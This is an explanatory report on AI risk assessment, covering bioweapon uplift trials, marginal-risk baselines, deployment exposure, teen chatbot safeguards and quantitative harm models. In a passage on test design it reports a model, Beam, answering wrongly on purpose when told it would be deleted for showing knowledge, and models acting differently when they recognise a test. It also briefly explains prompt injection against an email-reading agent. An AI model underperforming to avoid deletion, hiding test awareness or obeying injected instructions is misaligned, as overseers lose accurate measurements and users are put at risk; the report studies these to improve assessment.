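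Lack of practice was only part of the explanation. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists risk relying too much on inexperience as a defence. The trial gives this argument some support, because more than half of the beginners without AI succeeded in growing cells, a task Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to struggle with.

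### What newer models have changed

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models' advice had become more accurate by 2026. In one of their examples, a 2026 model recommended the right materials after a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones.

Anthropic found a similar improvement when it asked biologists with PhDs to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. But no protocol was complete, and Anthropic had decided that a notable result would require fewer than 1.8 failures. The numbers are also noisy. In an earlier trial with slightly different conditions, ten users of Opus 4.5 averaged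 5.6 failures, fewer than the users of the newer Opus 4.6.

Earlier trials fit the same upward trend. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial of Claude 3 that found no significant uplift and a later one that reported uplift of 1.7 times for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.5 times for Claude Opus 4. The latest increase may have been smaller. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that biology experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Experts who had also tried its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the new model the same or lower.

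These newer results do not overturn the 2025 finding about physical work, because none of them comes from beginners working in a laboratory. But it is unsafe to apply that finding to current models, because wrong advice contributed to the failures and the advice has since improved. Reflection AI has started laboratory trials for more capable models. Such trials are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, when newer models were already in use. Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, on the grounds that the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment.

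Simulated laboratory work is a quicker substitute. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which an outside group measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. The test leaves out the mistakes a beginner would make by hand, and this omission is realistic only if an attacker can get access to an automated laboratory.

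### How the design of a test affects the answer

A developer can test a model with or without its safeguards. A test without safeguards measures the hazard itself. Anthropic used a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards for its protocol trial, because refusals would have hidden what information the model could provide. A test with safeguards shows what an ordinary user could get. In the digital trial, which used models with safeguards, about 90% of participants gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. A hosted model needs both tests, because comparing them is the only way to tell how much the safeguards achieve. For downloadable weights, the assessment should rest on the test without safeguards. Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests in one benchmark, more than almost all of its rivals, but someone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

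Testers also decide how much effort to put into bringing out a model's ability. Anthropic gave its models search and research tools, refined the prompts after failures and reported the highest score from several versions, which estimates what a skilled attacker could get. The laboratory trial gives a better estimate of what an unskilled attacker would probably get, because its beginners had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at. On one molecular biology benchmark in the digital trial, models working alone scored 49%, while beginners using models scored 25%, so a trial with beginners can understate the hazard.

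The choice of participants should depend on the threat. Anthropic has separate thresholds for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons and for helping well-resourced teams develop new ones. A trial with undergraduates is mainly relevant to the first. Experience also affects how much a model helps people. Testers of Mythos 5.1 found that users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. In a defensive exercise on crop disease, Anthropic paired biologists with people skilled at using AI, and graders could not reliably tell the work of teams with plant disease specialists from that of teams without them. A real group might also recruit someone skilled at using AI, but few trials of beginners include such a person.

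When a model itself might do harm, assessors must measure what it tends to do as well as its uplift. An agent that manages a company's servers, for example, can cause damage without a hostile user. In its tests for loss of control, Reflection AI gave Beam opportunities to misbehave and checked whether a second model could detect the misbehaviour. Since some models behave differently when they recognise a test, the company also checked how often Beam mentioned being tested. Beam did so about as often in safety tests as in normal use, excluding tests of deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. But as Reflection AI points out, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

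A model's tendencies can also distort measurements of its ability. In another test, Reflection AI told models that they would be deleted if they showed advanced knowledge. One of them, Beam, gave deliberately wrong answers often enough for the company to study the behaviour. A low score may be a poor measure of what such a model can do.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond the tools already available. The estimate depends on which tools the assessor counts as available. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet alone, whereas Reflection AI compared Beam with Kimi K3, another model that anyone can download. In the company's trial, 20 people without scientific training, ten using each model, had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But nine of the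 ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives beginners material help. The many zeros suggest this, but the trial had no group without AI, so it could not measure what either model adds to a web search. It addresses the narrower question of whether releasing Beam adds risk when Kimi K3 is already available, and it found no sign that it does, although 20 people are too few to rule that out.

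A single developer can reasonably ask the narrower question. If attackers can already download an equally helpful model, withholding Beam protects nobody. The objection is that each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If the risk starts at 100 on some index and five developers in turn release models that each add 10% to the current level, it ends at about 161.

| Release | Added to the previous level | Risk afterwards | Added since the start |
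|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 110 | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 121 | 21% |
| 3 | 10% | 133 | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 146 | 46% |
| 5 | 10% | 161 | 61% |

If every developer follows a rule against adding more than 25% to the risk, all five models pass, but together they still raise it by 61%. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, calls this "risk creep". It adds that one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everyone.

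Small increases are also hard to detect. The laboratory trial had 153 participants and would probably have missed a doubling of the odds, so a trial of that size would almost certainly miss a 10% increase. Each of the five developers could therefore truthfully report that it had found no significant uplift.

The usual response is to keep a fixed baseline as well. If the same 25% limit were measured from the start, the third release in the example would fail. Anthropic measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much less capable. A fixed baseline also makes the effect easier to detect, because the accumulated difference is larger than any single step.

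The Frontier Model Forum notes that fixed baselines could hold back a careful developer while others release similar models with weaker safeguards, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Fixed baselines are also becoming harder to reproduce. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, and four people in the internet group still reported using them occasionally.

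Most developers in the Forum's survey compared their models with what was currently available. Microsoft counted existing downloadable models, and Meta looked for outcomes that existing tools, including other advanced models, did not already make possible. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparable model without similar protection, provided it could confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also committed to staying more protective than the rival. Because OpenAI had to check the overall risk, its decision would not depend only on the risk added by the latest change.

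The two baselines can lead to different responses. When the latest step is small but the total since 2023 is large, a single developer may achieve little by holding back its model, but potential victims still need protection against the full 61%.

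## Estimating exposure and vulnerability

An uplift trial can show how much a model helps one person, but an assessor has to look at a particular deployment to estimate how many people will have that help and whom it could harm.

### Describing a deployment

The assessor starts by writing down what the developer, or a company that builds on the model, plans to do over a stated period. Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent that answers customers' questions and pays refunds. With made-up figures, the description might look like this:

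| What to record | The shop's agent | Source of the information | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release condition | Hosted service for anyone with an account | The shop's plans | Customers share accounts |
| Number and kind of users | 2 million customers, perhaps 50,000 of them under 18 | Account records, surveys | Some people give a false age |
| Tools and permissions | Reads orders and emails, pays refunds of up to $200 | Software settings | Staff may widen the permissions later |
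| Systems within reach | Order database, payment system | Network maps, access tests | Connections that nobody wrote down |
| Third parties | Anyone whose address is in the database | Interviews, complaints | They may have no account, so usage figures omit them |

*The model may not be your biggest risk* (Lorica, 2026) argues that a mediocre model with broad permission to change things can be more dangerous than a stronger one in a tightly closed environment. If the shop's agent could only read orders, it might misinform a customer or reveal someone's address. If it can also pay refunds, a fault or fraud can cost the shop money until somebody notices. If the agent pays at most 500 refunds a day and staff check them every evening, the $200 limit on each refund keeps a day's loss to $100,000.

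An agent that reads email also takes in text from strangers. An attacker can redirect the agent by putting instructions in a message or on a web page, which is known as prompt injection. Lorica therefore recommends that companies enforce permissions outside the model, where a hostile message cannot change them. Prompt injection also means that far more people can influence the agent than an assessor would find on the customer list.

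A general-purpose chatbot has no single use, so Ferrigno and colleagues suggest starting with broad scenarios and dividing them into specific ones. "Law enforcement", for example, is too vague to assess, but it can be divided into facial recognition, predictive policing and the evaluation of evidence, which affect different people in different ways.

The description also needs a date because the assessor will have to update it, as participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) stressed. Exposure can begin before release, since a model under test may already be able to reach outside systems.

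### What each release condition changes

| Release condition | Who can use the model | What the developer can do if a problem appears |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees and the agents they run | Stop the model at once |
| Small trial | Invited testers | Read the logs, end the trial |
| Hosted, with vetting | People whose identity or employer the developer has checked | Read the logs, close accounts, add filters |
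| Hosted, open to the public | Anyone who signs up, and customers of other companies that build on the service | The same, but often without knowing who the users are |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware, and users of any service built on the weights | Publish an improved version and warn people |

Exposure usually grows from the top of the table to the bottom, but it depends on what a system can access as well as how many people use it. Internal use involves few people, yet an agent inside an AI company may be able to reach the company's code and the weights of its other models. A public chatbot that can only write text may have a thousand times as many users but no access to anything beyond its conversations with them.

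The last row differs from the others because the developer cannot reverse the decision. Every request to a hosted model passes through computers that the developer controls or rents, so switching the model off ends everyone's access. Weights are files, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model offline, alter it, and copy it for others. Nobody has a list of these copies, and they keep working even if the developer deletes the original files.

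A downloaded model is harder to recall than a car with faulty brakes. The car maker can trace most of the cars through registration records, and the owners want the repair, but a person who downloaded a model to attack others has no reason to replace it with a safer version. Use of an old model may fade as better ones appear, but its developer can do little to speed this up. The same is true when a model's weights were stolen rather than released.

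Download counts are a poor measure of exposure because a single download may serve one student for an afternoon or supply a product with a million users. Running downloaded weights can also protect privacy, since a hospital that runs them on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to an AI company.

### How well targets can defend themselves

Vulnerability covers two different things: how well the targets of an attack can withstand it, and how easily a product harms its own users. Good fraud checks make a bank hard to rob with an AI model's help, but they don't protect a customer who has become dependent on a chatbot.

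Internet scans can count the reachable machines that run outdated software. They miss most machines behind firewalls, and the count soon goes out of date because organisations install updates at very different speeds. Data on institutions are worse. A hospital may know whether its backups work and whether its staff could manage on paper for three days, but it has little reason to publish this. Records of past break-ins come mainly from victims who noticed and reported them.

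Vulnerability also depends on emergency plans. *Uncertainty within AI-related Risk* (2024) illustrates this with an earthquake, where response plans and temporary shelters matter as well as building standards. For a cyberattack on a hospital, the nearest equivalents to those plans and shelters are tested backups and a way to keep treating patients while the computers are down.

Even good records of past incidents can mislead. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that assessments based on past events can leave out or misjudge important risks. Companies may also be reluctant to share what they know. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, created because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators, and said that AI needs a similar neutral repository.

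### What 272 experts thought

When measurements are lacking, researchers can ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The panel included academics, policymakers, risk managers from large companies and staff of government AI safety institutes, according to MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers ran three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers.

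The experts rated the vulnerability of seven groups and 14 economic sectors to 24 risks on a scale from 1 to 5. AI users and members of the public indirectly affected by AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. AI developers mostly received 3 or 4, and companies that supply computing power or data mostly received 2. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They gave health care a 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance.

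Respondents agreed most about the extremes. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as 90% of answers falling within one point of the median. Respondents reached it for 81% of the group-and-risk pairs with a median of 5, but only 14% of those with a median of 3. Ratings in the middle of the scale are therefore of little help to an assessor.

The survey's definitions also differ from the ones used here. Saeri and colleagues split vulnerability into exposure and sensitivity. Exposure is how much a group's people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI systems, and sensitivity is how much the group would suffer if the hazard occurred. A clinic that uses no AI would have little exposure in their sense, but in disaster research it is exposed if an attacker can reach its computers, regardless of who uses the AI.

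Each rating combines exposure and vulnerability, so a 5 may mean heavy dependence on AI, weak defences or both, and these need different remedies. Sectors such as farming and hotels got lower ratings partly because they use less AI, so their ratings don't show that their computers are well protected. An assessor who multiplied these ratings by a separate estimate of exposure would count exposure twice.

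The experts also estimated severity, giving 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if governments and companies took no new AI-specific measures. The definition of catastrophic was broad and included a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the risks that worried the experts most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may not have captured everything the experts cared about. All these figures are opinions, so they are useful mainly where no measurements exist.

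### Small rates among a billion users

Developers have much better data about their own users. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a risk assessment by the American child-safety organisation Common Sense Media, cites OpenAI's figure of more than a billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026. Even 0.1% of those users is more than a million people.

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many users show signs of three problems in a given week:

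| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Among 800 million | Among 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* bases the first two totals on 800 million users, the figure current in October 2025. The last column assumes the rates have not changed since then. The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so the combined total among a billion users is between 1.5 million and 3.7 million.

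Such rare signs are hard to count. Suppose that 700,000 of a billion users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds 90% of them, or 630,000. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, that adds about a million people. The estimated rate would be 0.16%, more than double the true rate of 0.07%, and most of the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for rare diseases and warns that its estimates may change materially.

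The totals measure exposure, which is how many vulnerable people receive ChatGPT's replies each week. They do not show how many people it has harmed, because any group of a billion people includes many in distress, and some may get useful help from a chatbot.

In a test by OpenAI, clinicians compared answers from an updated GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations. They found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers about severe mental illness, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. In an automated test on mental health, 92% of the updated GPT-5's answers met OpenAI's standard, compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5.

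OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so multiplying the remaining 8% by 700,000 users would be wrong. In real conversations about suicide and self-harm, the company estimates that the update cut substandard answers by 65%. Without the starting rate, that estimate doesn't show how many substandard answers remain. If 10% of answers had been substandard before the update, 3.5% would be substandard after it, and 1.5 million people having one such conversation each a week would receive 52,500 substandard answers. If the starting rate had been 1%, they would receive 5,250, though neither figure would measure what happened to them afterwards.

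Human reviewers cannot easily read this many conversations. If each person read 1,000 a week, it would take 1,500 people to read 1.5 million in a week. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

Individual cases can show how harm might happen, but not how often. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot before her death, but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, who might have stepped in had they known. One case cannot show whether she would have told them without a chatbot.

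### Children, companionship and medical advice

Surveys are the main source of data on children's AI use, since developers' account records depend on the ages users give. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% use AI, nearly a quarter of them every day. More than four in ten said no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety. The polling firm invited the children through parents on its panel, and the children answered online in March 2026 (SSRS, *The Common Sense Media Census*, 2026). A parent's presence may have changed some of their answers.

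In LM Lamplighter (2026), 12% of respondents said they would take a question about their health or body to a chatbot first, rather than to a parent, teacher or other trusted adult. Among daily users, 27% said so. The sample included about 290 daily users, so chance could move the 27% by about five percentage points either way, which is less than the gap between the two figures.

Zimmermann, in *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*, reports that 42% of daily users said a month without AI would be hard, compared with about a fifth of young people overall. Daily use may create dependence, or children who already feel lonely or struggle with homework may use AI more. A child might also miss a homework tool without being worryingly dependent on it.

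In another American survey, 72% of people aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. These shares are far above the 0.15% of ChatGPT users with signs of heightened attachment. The figures cover different products and age groups, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest that using chatbots for company is much more common than troubling reliance on them. Counting everyone who talks to a companion would therefore greatly overstate the number of people at serious risk.

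The evidence about how AI affects people is weaker than the evidence about how many people use it. Surveys cannot separate cause from effect, and tests of AI replies don't measure what people do with them. Lorica describes a preprint with five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could say they did not know. People with AI advice hardly ever chose that option. They answered correctly about one-third as often as people without it, and their confidence nearly doubled.

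The experiments suggest that a wrong answer from a model may replace a sensible "I don't know", a danger that a test of the model alone would miss. Difficult questions are a harsh test, though, and a model may do well on the health questions that people usually ask. How much a wrong answer matters in medicine also depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Someone who would have called a doctor loses more from it than someone who would have guessed.

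A chatbot may also weaken its own referral to a professional by offering to make the assessment itself. When Common Sense Media's testers asked ChatGPT about the timing of puberty, as a 13-year-old girl might, it suggested seeing a paediatrician and then offered to judge whether the girl's age was in the usual range.

### Character.AI

Character.AI let users talk with AI-generated characters. Egypt Independent reports that families sued the company and OpenAI, alleging that the apps had played a role in teenagers' suicides or mental health problems. Character.AI later stopped teenagers from having back-and-forth conversations with its characters.

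The families sued and the company changed its product. The change was not an admission, and the product's contribution to a death remains an allegation. Testers for Common Sense Media found that users could easily get round the age limits on companion apps and Character.AI's safeguards for teenagers, according to *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’*. This shows that teenagers could reach the harmful material, but not that the material caused any particular death. A court judging a single case would need the conversations, the person's medical history and evidence about other pressures in their life. Researchers would have to compare similar groups with and without the product to estimate its effect on teenagers in general.

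The alleged harm depended on who was talking to the model and for how long, and required no skill at virology or hacking. Even a fairly weak model can keep up a friendly conversation for hours. Tests for manipulation come closest to measuring this danger, but a short experiment with adult volunteers would reveal little about months of intimate conversation with a lonely 14-year-old. A company that tested only for the usual dangerous capabilities could have released such a product without crossing a threshold. An assessment of exposure and vulnerability would have started with the young users.

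### Checking users' ages

A developer has to identify minors before it can give them special protection. The simplest method is to ask users their age. Testers for Common Sense Media entered ages when they opened their ChatGPT accounts, and nobody asked them for proof. In a separate assessment, Common Sense Media (2026) criticised xAI's chatbot, Grok, for poor identification of users under 18.

OpenAI began predicting users' ages in January 2026. It applies extra safeguards when an account probably belongs to someone under 18, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The prediction uses signals such as conversation topics, the times of day when the person is active, the account's age and the age the person gave.

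The system mistakes some adults for minors and some minors for adults. It classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder, and about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week. Multiplying these figures gives 12 million unprotected minors, which is probably too high because teenagers who state their real age get the safeguards automatically, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

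Common Sense Media tried to get ChatGPT to switch accounts registered to 19-year-olds to its version for teenagers. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 messages on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Some said outright that they were 13, and ChatGPT's replies gave that age correctly, but no account switched. ChatGPT can therefore acknowledge a user's age without turning on the safeguards, which could easily mislead a parent. The testers used only a few accounts for a week, so the result does not give an error rate for the whole service.

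The opposite mistake affects adults. An adult whom OpenAI wrongly places in the teenage version can prove their age through an outside company, Persona, which may ask for an official ID or a selfie video, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes. A stricter system would protect more minors but send more adults to that check. Here are two made-up settings for a service with 100 million minors and 900 million adults:

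| Setting | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 12%, or 12 million | 2%, or 18 million |
| Strict | 6%, or 6 million | 5%, or 45 million |

The strict setting protects 6 million more minors, but 27 million more adults must prove their age or use a restricted service. Some will not want to give a company their passport to discuss their health. Predicting age also reduces everyone's privacy, because it relies on what people talk about and when.

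The right balance depends on what the age check protects, since a 12% error rate matters less for homework reminders than for erotic content. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" with erotic content, and its wellbeing advisory board reportedly opposed the plan unanimously. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, adds that the error rate was among the worries inside the company, which has postponed the launch indefinitely.

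### Do the safeguards for teenagers work?

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of filters, instructions and settings for users aged 13 to 17 that includes alerts to parents. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts shortly before the launch and again afterwards, using more than 4,000 prompts in total. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a referral to outside help.

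| Replies to those 201 prompts | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Some topics changed much more than the averages show. The share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in 27 of 30 replies about ADHD where the experts thought none were necessary, which could teach teenagers to ignore such resources. Follow-up questions, such as whether the user was safe at that moment, almost disappeared.

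Common Sense Media rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18, but the numbers don't necessarily lead to that rating. The clinicians thought much of the content of the replies was sound, and in some areas better than before. ChatGPT also consistently refused romantic and sexual roleplay when users asked for it directly. The organisation campaigns for restrictions on AI companions for minors, although it gave OpenAI a chance to correct factual errors before publication. The comparison cannot show that the new settings caused the changes, because OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between the two rounds.

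The alerts to parents did worse. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked that long. In the longer tests, which lasted weeks, four alerts arrived. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after.

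Even a reliable alert would reach only parents who had linked their accounts, and a teenager can undo the link at any time. Alerting a parent could also put a teenager in danger, as it might for one the testers invented, a 14-year-old girl with an abusive father. Such a child needs privacy from her parent to be safe, and a message to another trusted adult or a professional may protect her better.

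Other controls were easy to avoid. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, but a teenager can bypass this limit by changing the device's time zone. An assessor should therefore record how often a safeguard worked in tests and how many users it covers, not just that it exists. If a safeguard works 80% of the time but only half of families switch it on, it protects 40% of teenagers.

### Response as a fourth factor

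AI can cause harm without an attacker or a person in distress. For example, a court that relies on faulty software to predict reoffending may treat a defendant unfairly even though nobody is physically injured or loses money. In Ferrigno and colleagues' four-factor model, the likelihood of such an event depends on the hazards and the measures against them, called the response. Its severity depends on how intense the hazard is, what is exposed and how vulnerable the affected people are.

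The assessor then weighs the remaining risk against the benefits, which takes a legal judgement rather than a numerical score. For facial recognition in public places, the assessor asks whether it would reduce crime, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the benefits outweigh the loss of privacy. Ferrigno and colleagues think the system might pass, but only with audits for bias and proper supervision.

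Ferrigno and colleagues show how much depends on deployment with the example of a university that uses AI to help award scholarships. If the university asks for students' consent and stores little data, the system supports their privacy. If it skips consent, the system supports social assistance when it ranks students by low income, or merit when it ranks them by academic record, in both cases at the expense of privacy. For this reason, they criticise the EU's AI Act for classing systems as high-risk by intended use, which can make the rules too strict for some deployments and too lenient for others.

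Exposure has an unusual meaning in this model. In the court example, legal principles such as equality and the right to a defence are exposed, rather than the defendant. In the instructions for judging severity, the AI system and its applications are exposed. An assessor who wants to know how many people a system could harm would have to count them separately.

Listing response separately lets the assessor estimate the risk with and without each safeguard. It can also lead to double counting, since disaster researchers often treat emergency plans as part of vulnerability. If a safeguard halves 1,000 expected cases of harm, an assessor who enters it under both vulnerability and response will get 250 instead of 500. The model also links response only to likelihood, although some measures limit the harm after an error has occurred. A right of appeal, for example, may let a defendant get a wrong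 score corrected before going to prison, even though it doesn't make a wrong score less likely.

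## Combining the parts into an estimate of harm

To compare releases, a developer has to combine three things into one figure: how much a model helps an attacker, who is likely to use it, and how well the targets can defend themselves. The most direct way is to estimate the harm in a year with the model available and subtract the harm that would have happened without it.

### The formula

Harm can come about in several ways, or pathways, such as phishing emails or attacks that lock a company's files for ransom. For each pathway, the assessor multiplies three numbers:

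Expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The assessor does this once with the model and once for the baseline, then adds up the differences:

Added harm = Σ [(N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)]

N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. Values marked 1 are with the model, and those marked 0 are without it. Σ means adding up the results for all pathways. The formula also works for accidents if "attempts" means occasions when something could go wrong, such as conversations where someone asks a chatbot about a medicine.

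Hazard, exposure and vulnerability do not match the three numbers one to one:

| Number | Hazard | Exposure | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Automation lets one attacker try more targets | More hostile people have the model, and more targets are within reach | Easy targets attract more attempts |
| Probability of success | The model writes better attacks | More of the target's systems are open to the internet | Software is out of date |
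| Harm per success | The model helps an intruder get further | More people depend on the system | There are no working backups |

The assessor often has to calculate the probability of success separately. If an attacker must complete several steps, the assessor multiplies the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. If either of two routes will do, the assessor works out the chance that both fail and subtracts it from 1. For example, an attacker might have a 30% chance of getting in by phishing and a 20% chance of getting in through a software flaw. If the attacker can try both routes and they are independent, both fail 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8), so the attacker gets in 44% of the time.

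### An invented example

Suppose criminals attempt one kind of cyberattack 10,000 times a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. A developer then releases a new model to the public. More people try the attack, and more of them succeed.

| | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | $200 million |
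| With public access to the model | 12,000 | 3% | 360 | $360 million |
| Added by the model | | | 160 | $160 million |

To compare other ways of releasing the model, the assessor can multiply the added harm under public access by an exposure multiplier for each one. If the multiplier is 0.1 for release to vetted users, that release adds $16 million in harm. If it is 2 for downloadable weights, posting them adds $320 million.

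The multiplier applies only to the added harm, because vetting the users of a new model doesn't stop attacks that criminals were already making without it. Multiplying the full $360 million by 0.1 would give $36 million, which wrongly treats most of those attacks as prevented.

Now suppose defences improve, so that 1.5% of attempts succeed without the model and 2.2% succeed with it. The baseline falls to $150 million, the total with the model falls to $264 million, and the model adds $114 million. The $114 million figure is right if the defences would have improved anyway. But if defenders made the improvements only because the developer gave them the model first, the baseline remains $200 million and the release adds $64 million.

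The original $160 million has three sources. The extra attempts would add $40 million at the old success rate, and the higher success rate would add $100 million with the old number of attempts. The other $20 million comes from the extra attempts also succeeding more often. In this example, the model adds more harm by raising the success rate than by increasing the number of attempts.

That does not make the success rate the most important number to pin down. A 10% error in either the attempts or the success rate with the model changes the answer by the same $36 million. What matters is how wrong each number could plausibly be, which the assessor can test by changing one at a time:

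| Number varied | Plausible range | Added harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with the model | 11,000 to 14,000 | $130 million to $220 million |
| Success rate with the model | 2.2% to 4% | $64 million to $280 million |
| Harm per success, with and without the model | $0.3 million to $4 million | $48 million to $640 million |

In this case, the assessor knows least about how much victims lose in a successful attack, so better records of those losses would narrow the estimate of harm more than another test of the model's hacking skill.

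### SaferAI's method

Real assessments do not start with convenient numbers. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed a way to estimate them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per success.
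3. Estimate all of these without AI, using past incidents where possible.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability, usually benchmarks, that are relevant to each number.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could do tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total harm.

In the second step, the assessor must decide how finely to divide an attack. Small steps are easier to think about and make it easier to see where a safeguard would help most. But Murray and colleagues warn that a detailed list of steps will leave out some of the routes attackers use, while an expert who judges the attack as a whole may allow for those routes without naming them. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate separate steps, so the combined figure may not match any attack that could happen.

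To check the third step, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one baseline, along with the reasons given for them, and asked a cybersecurity expert to review the whole set. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch bad figures in a well-documented field, though the check used only one reviewer.

For the last step, SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range of uncertainty, and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the results show how likely different totals are, given what the experts believe.

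### Nine kinds of cyberattack

SaferAI published its first results in December 2025, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They measured AI ability with Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them.

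Human experts made the estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten numbers at five levels of AI ability, 50 in all, and then revise them after a group discussion. Because this took so long, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts to make the estimates for the other eight scenarios. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

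In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for phishing, but this result relies heavily on the simulated experts' general beliefs about AI because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. No single factor explained the increases across all nine scenarios.

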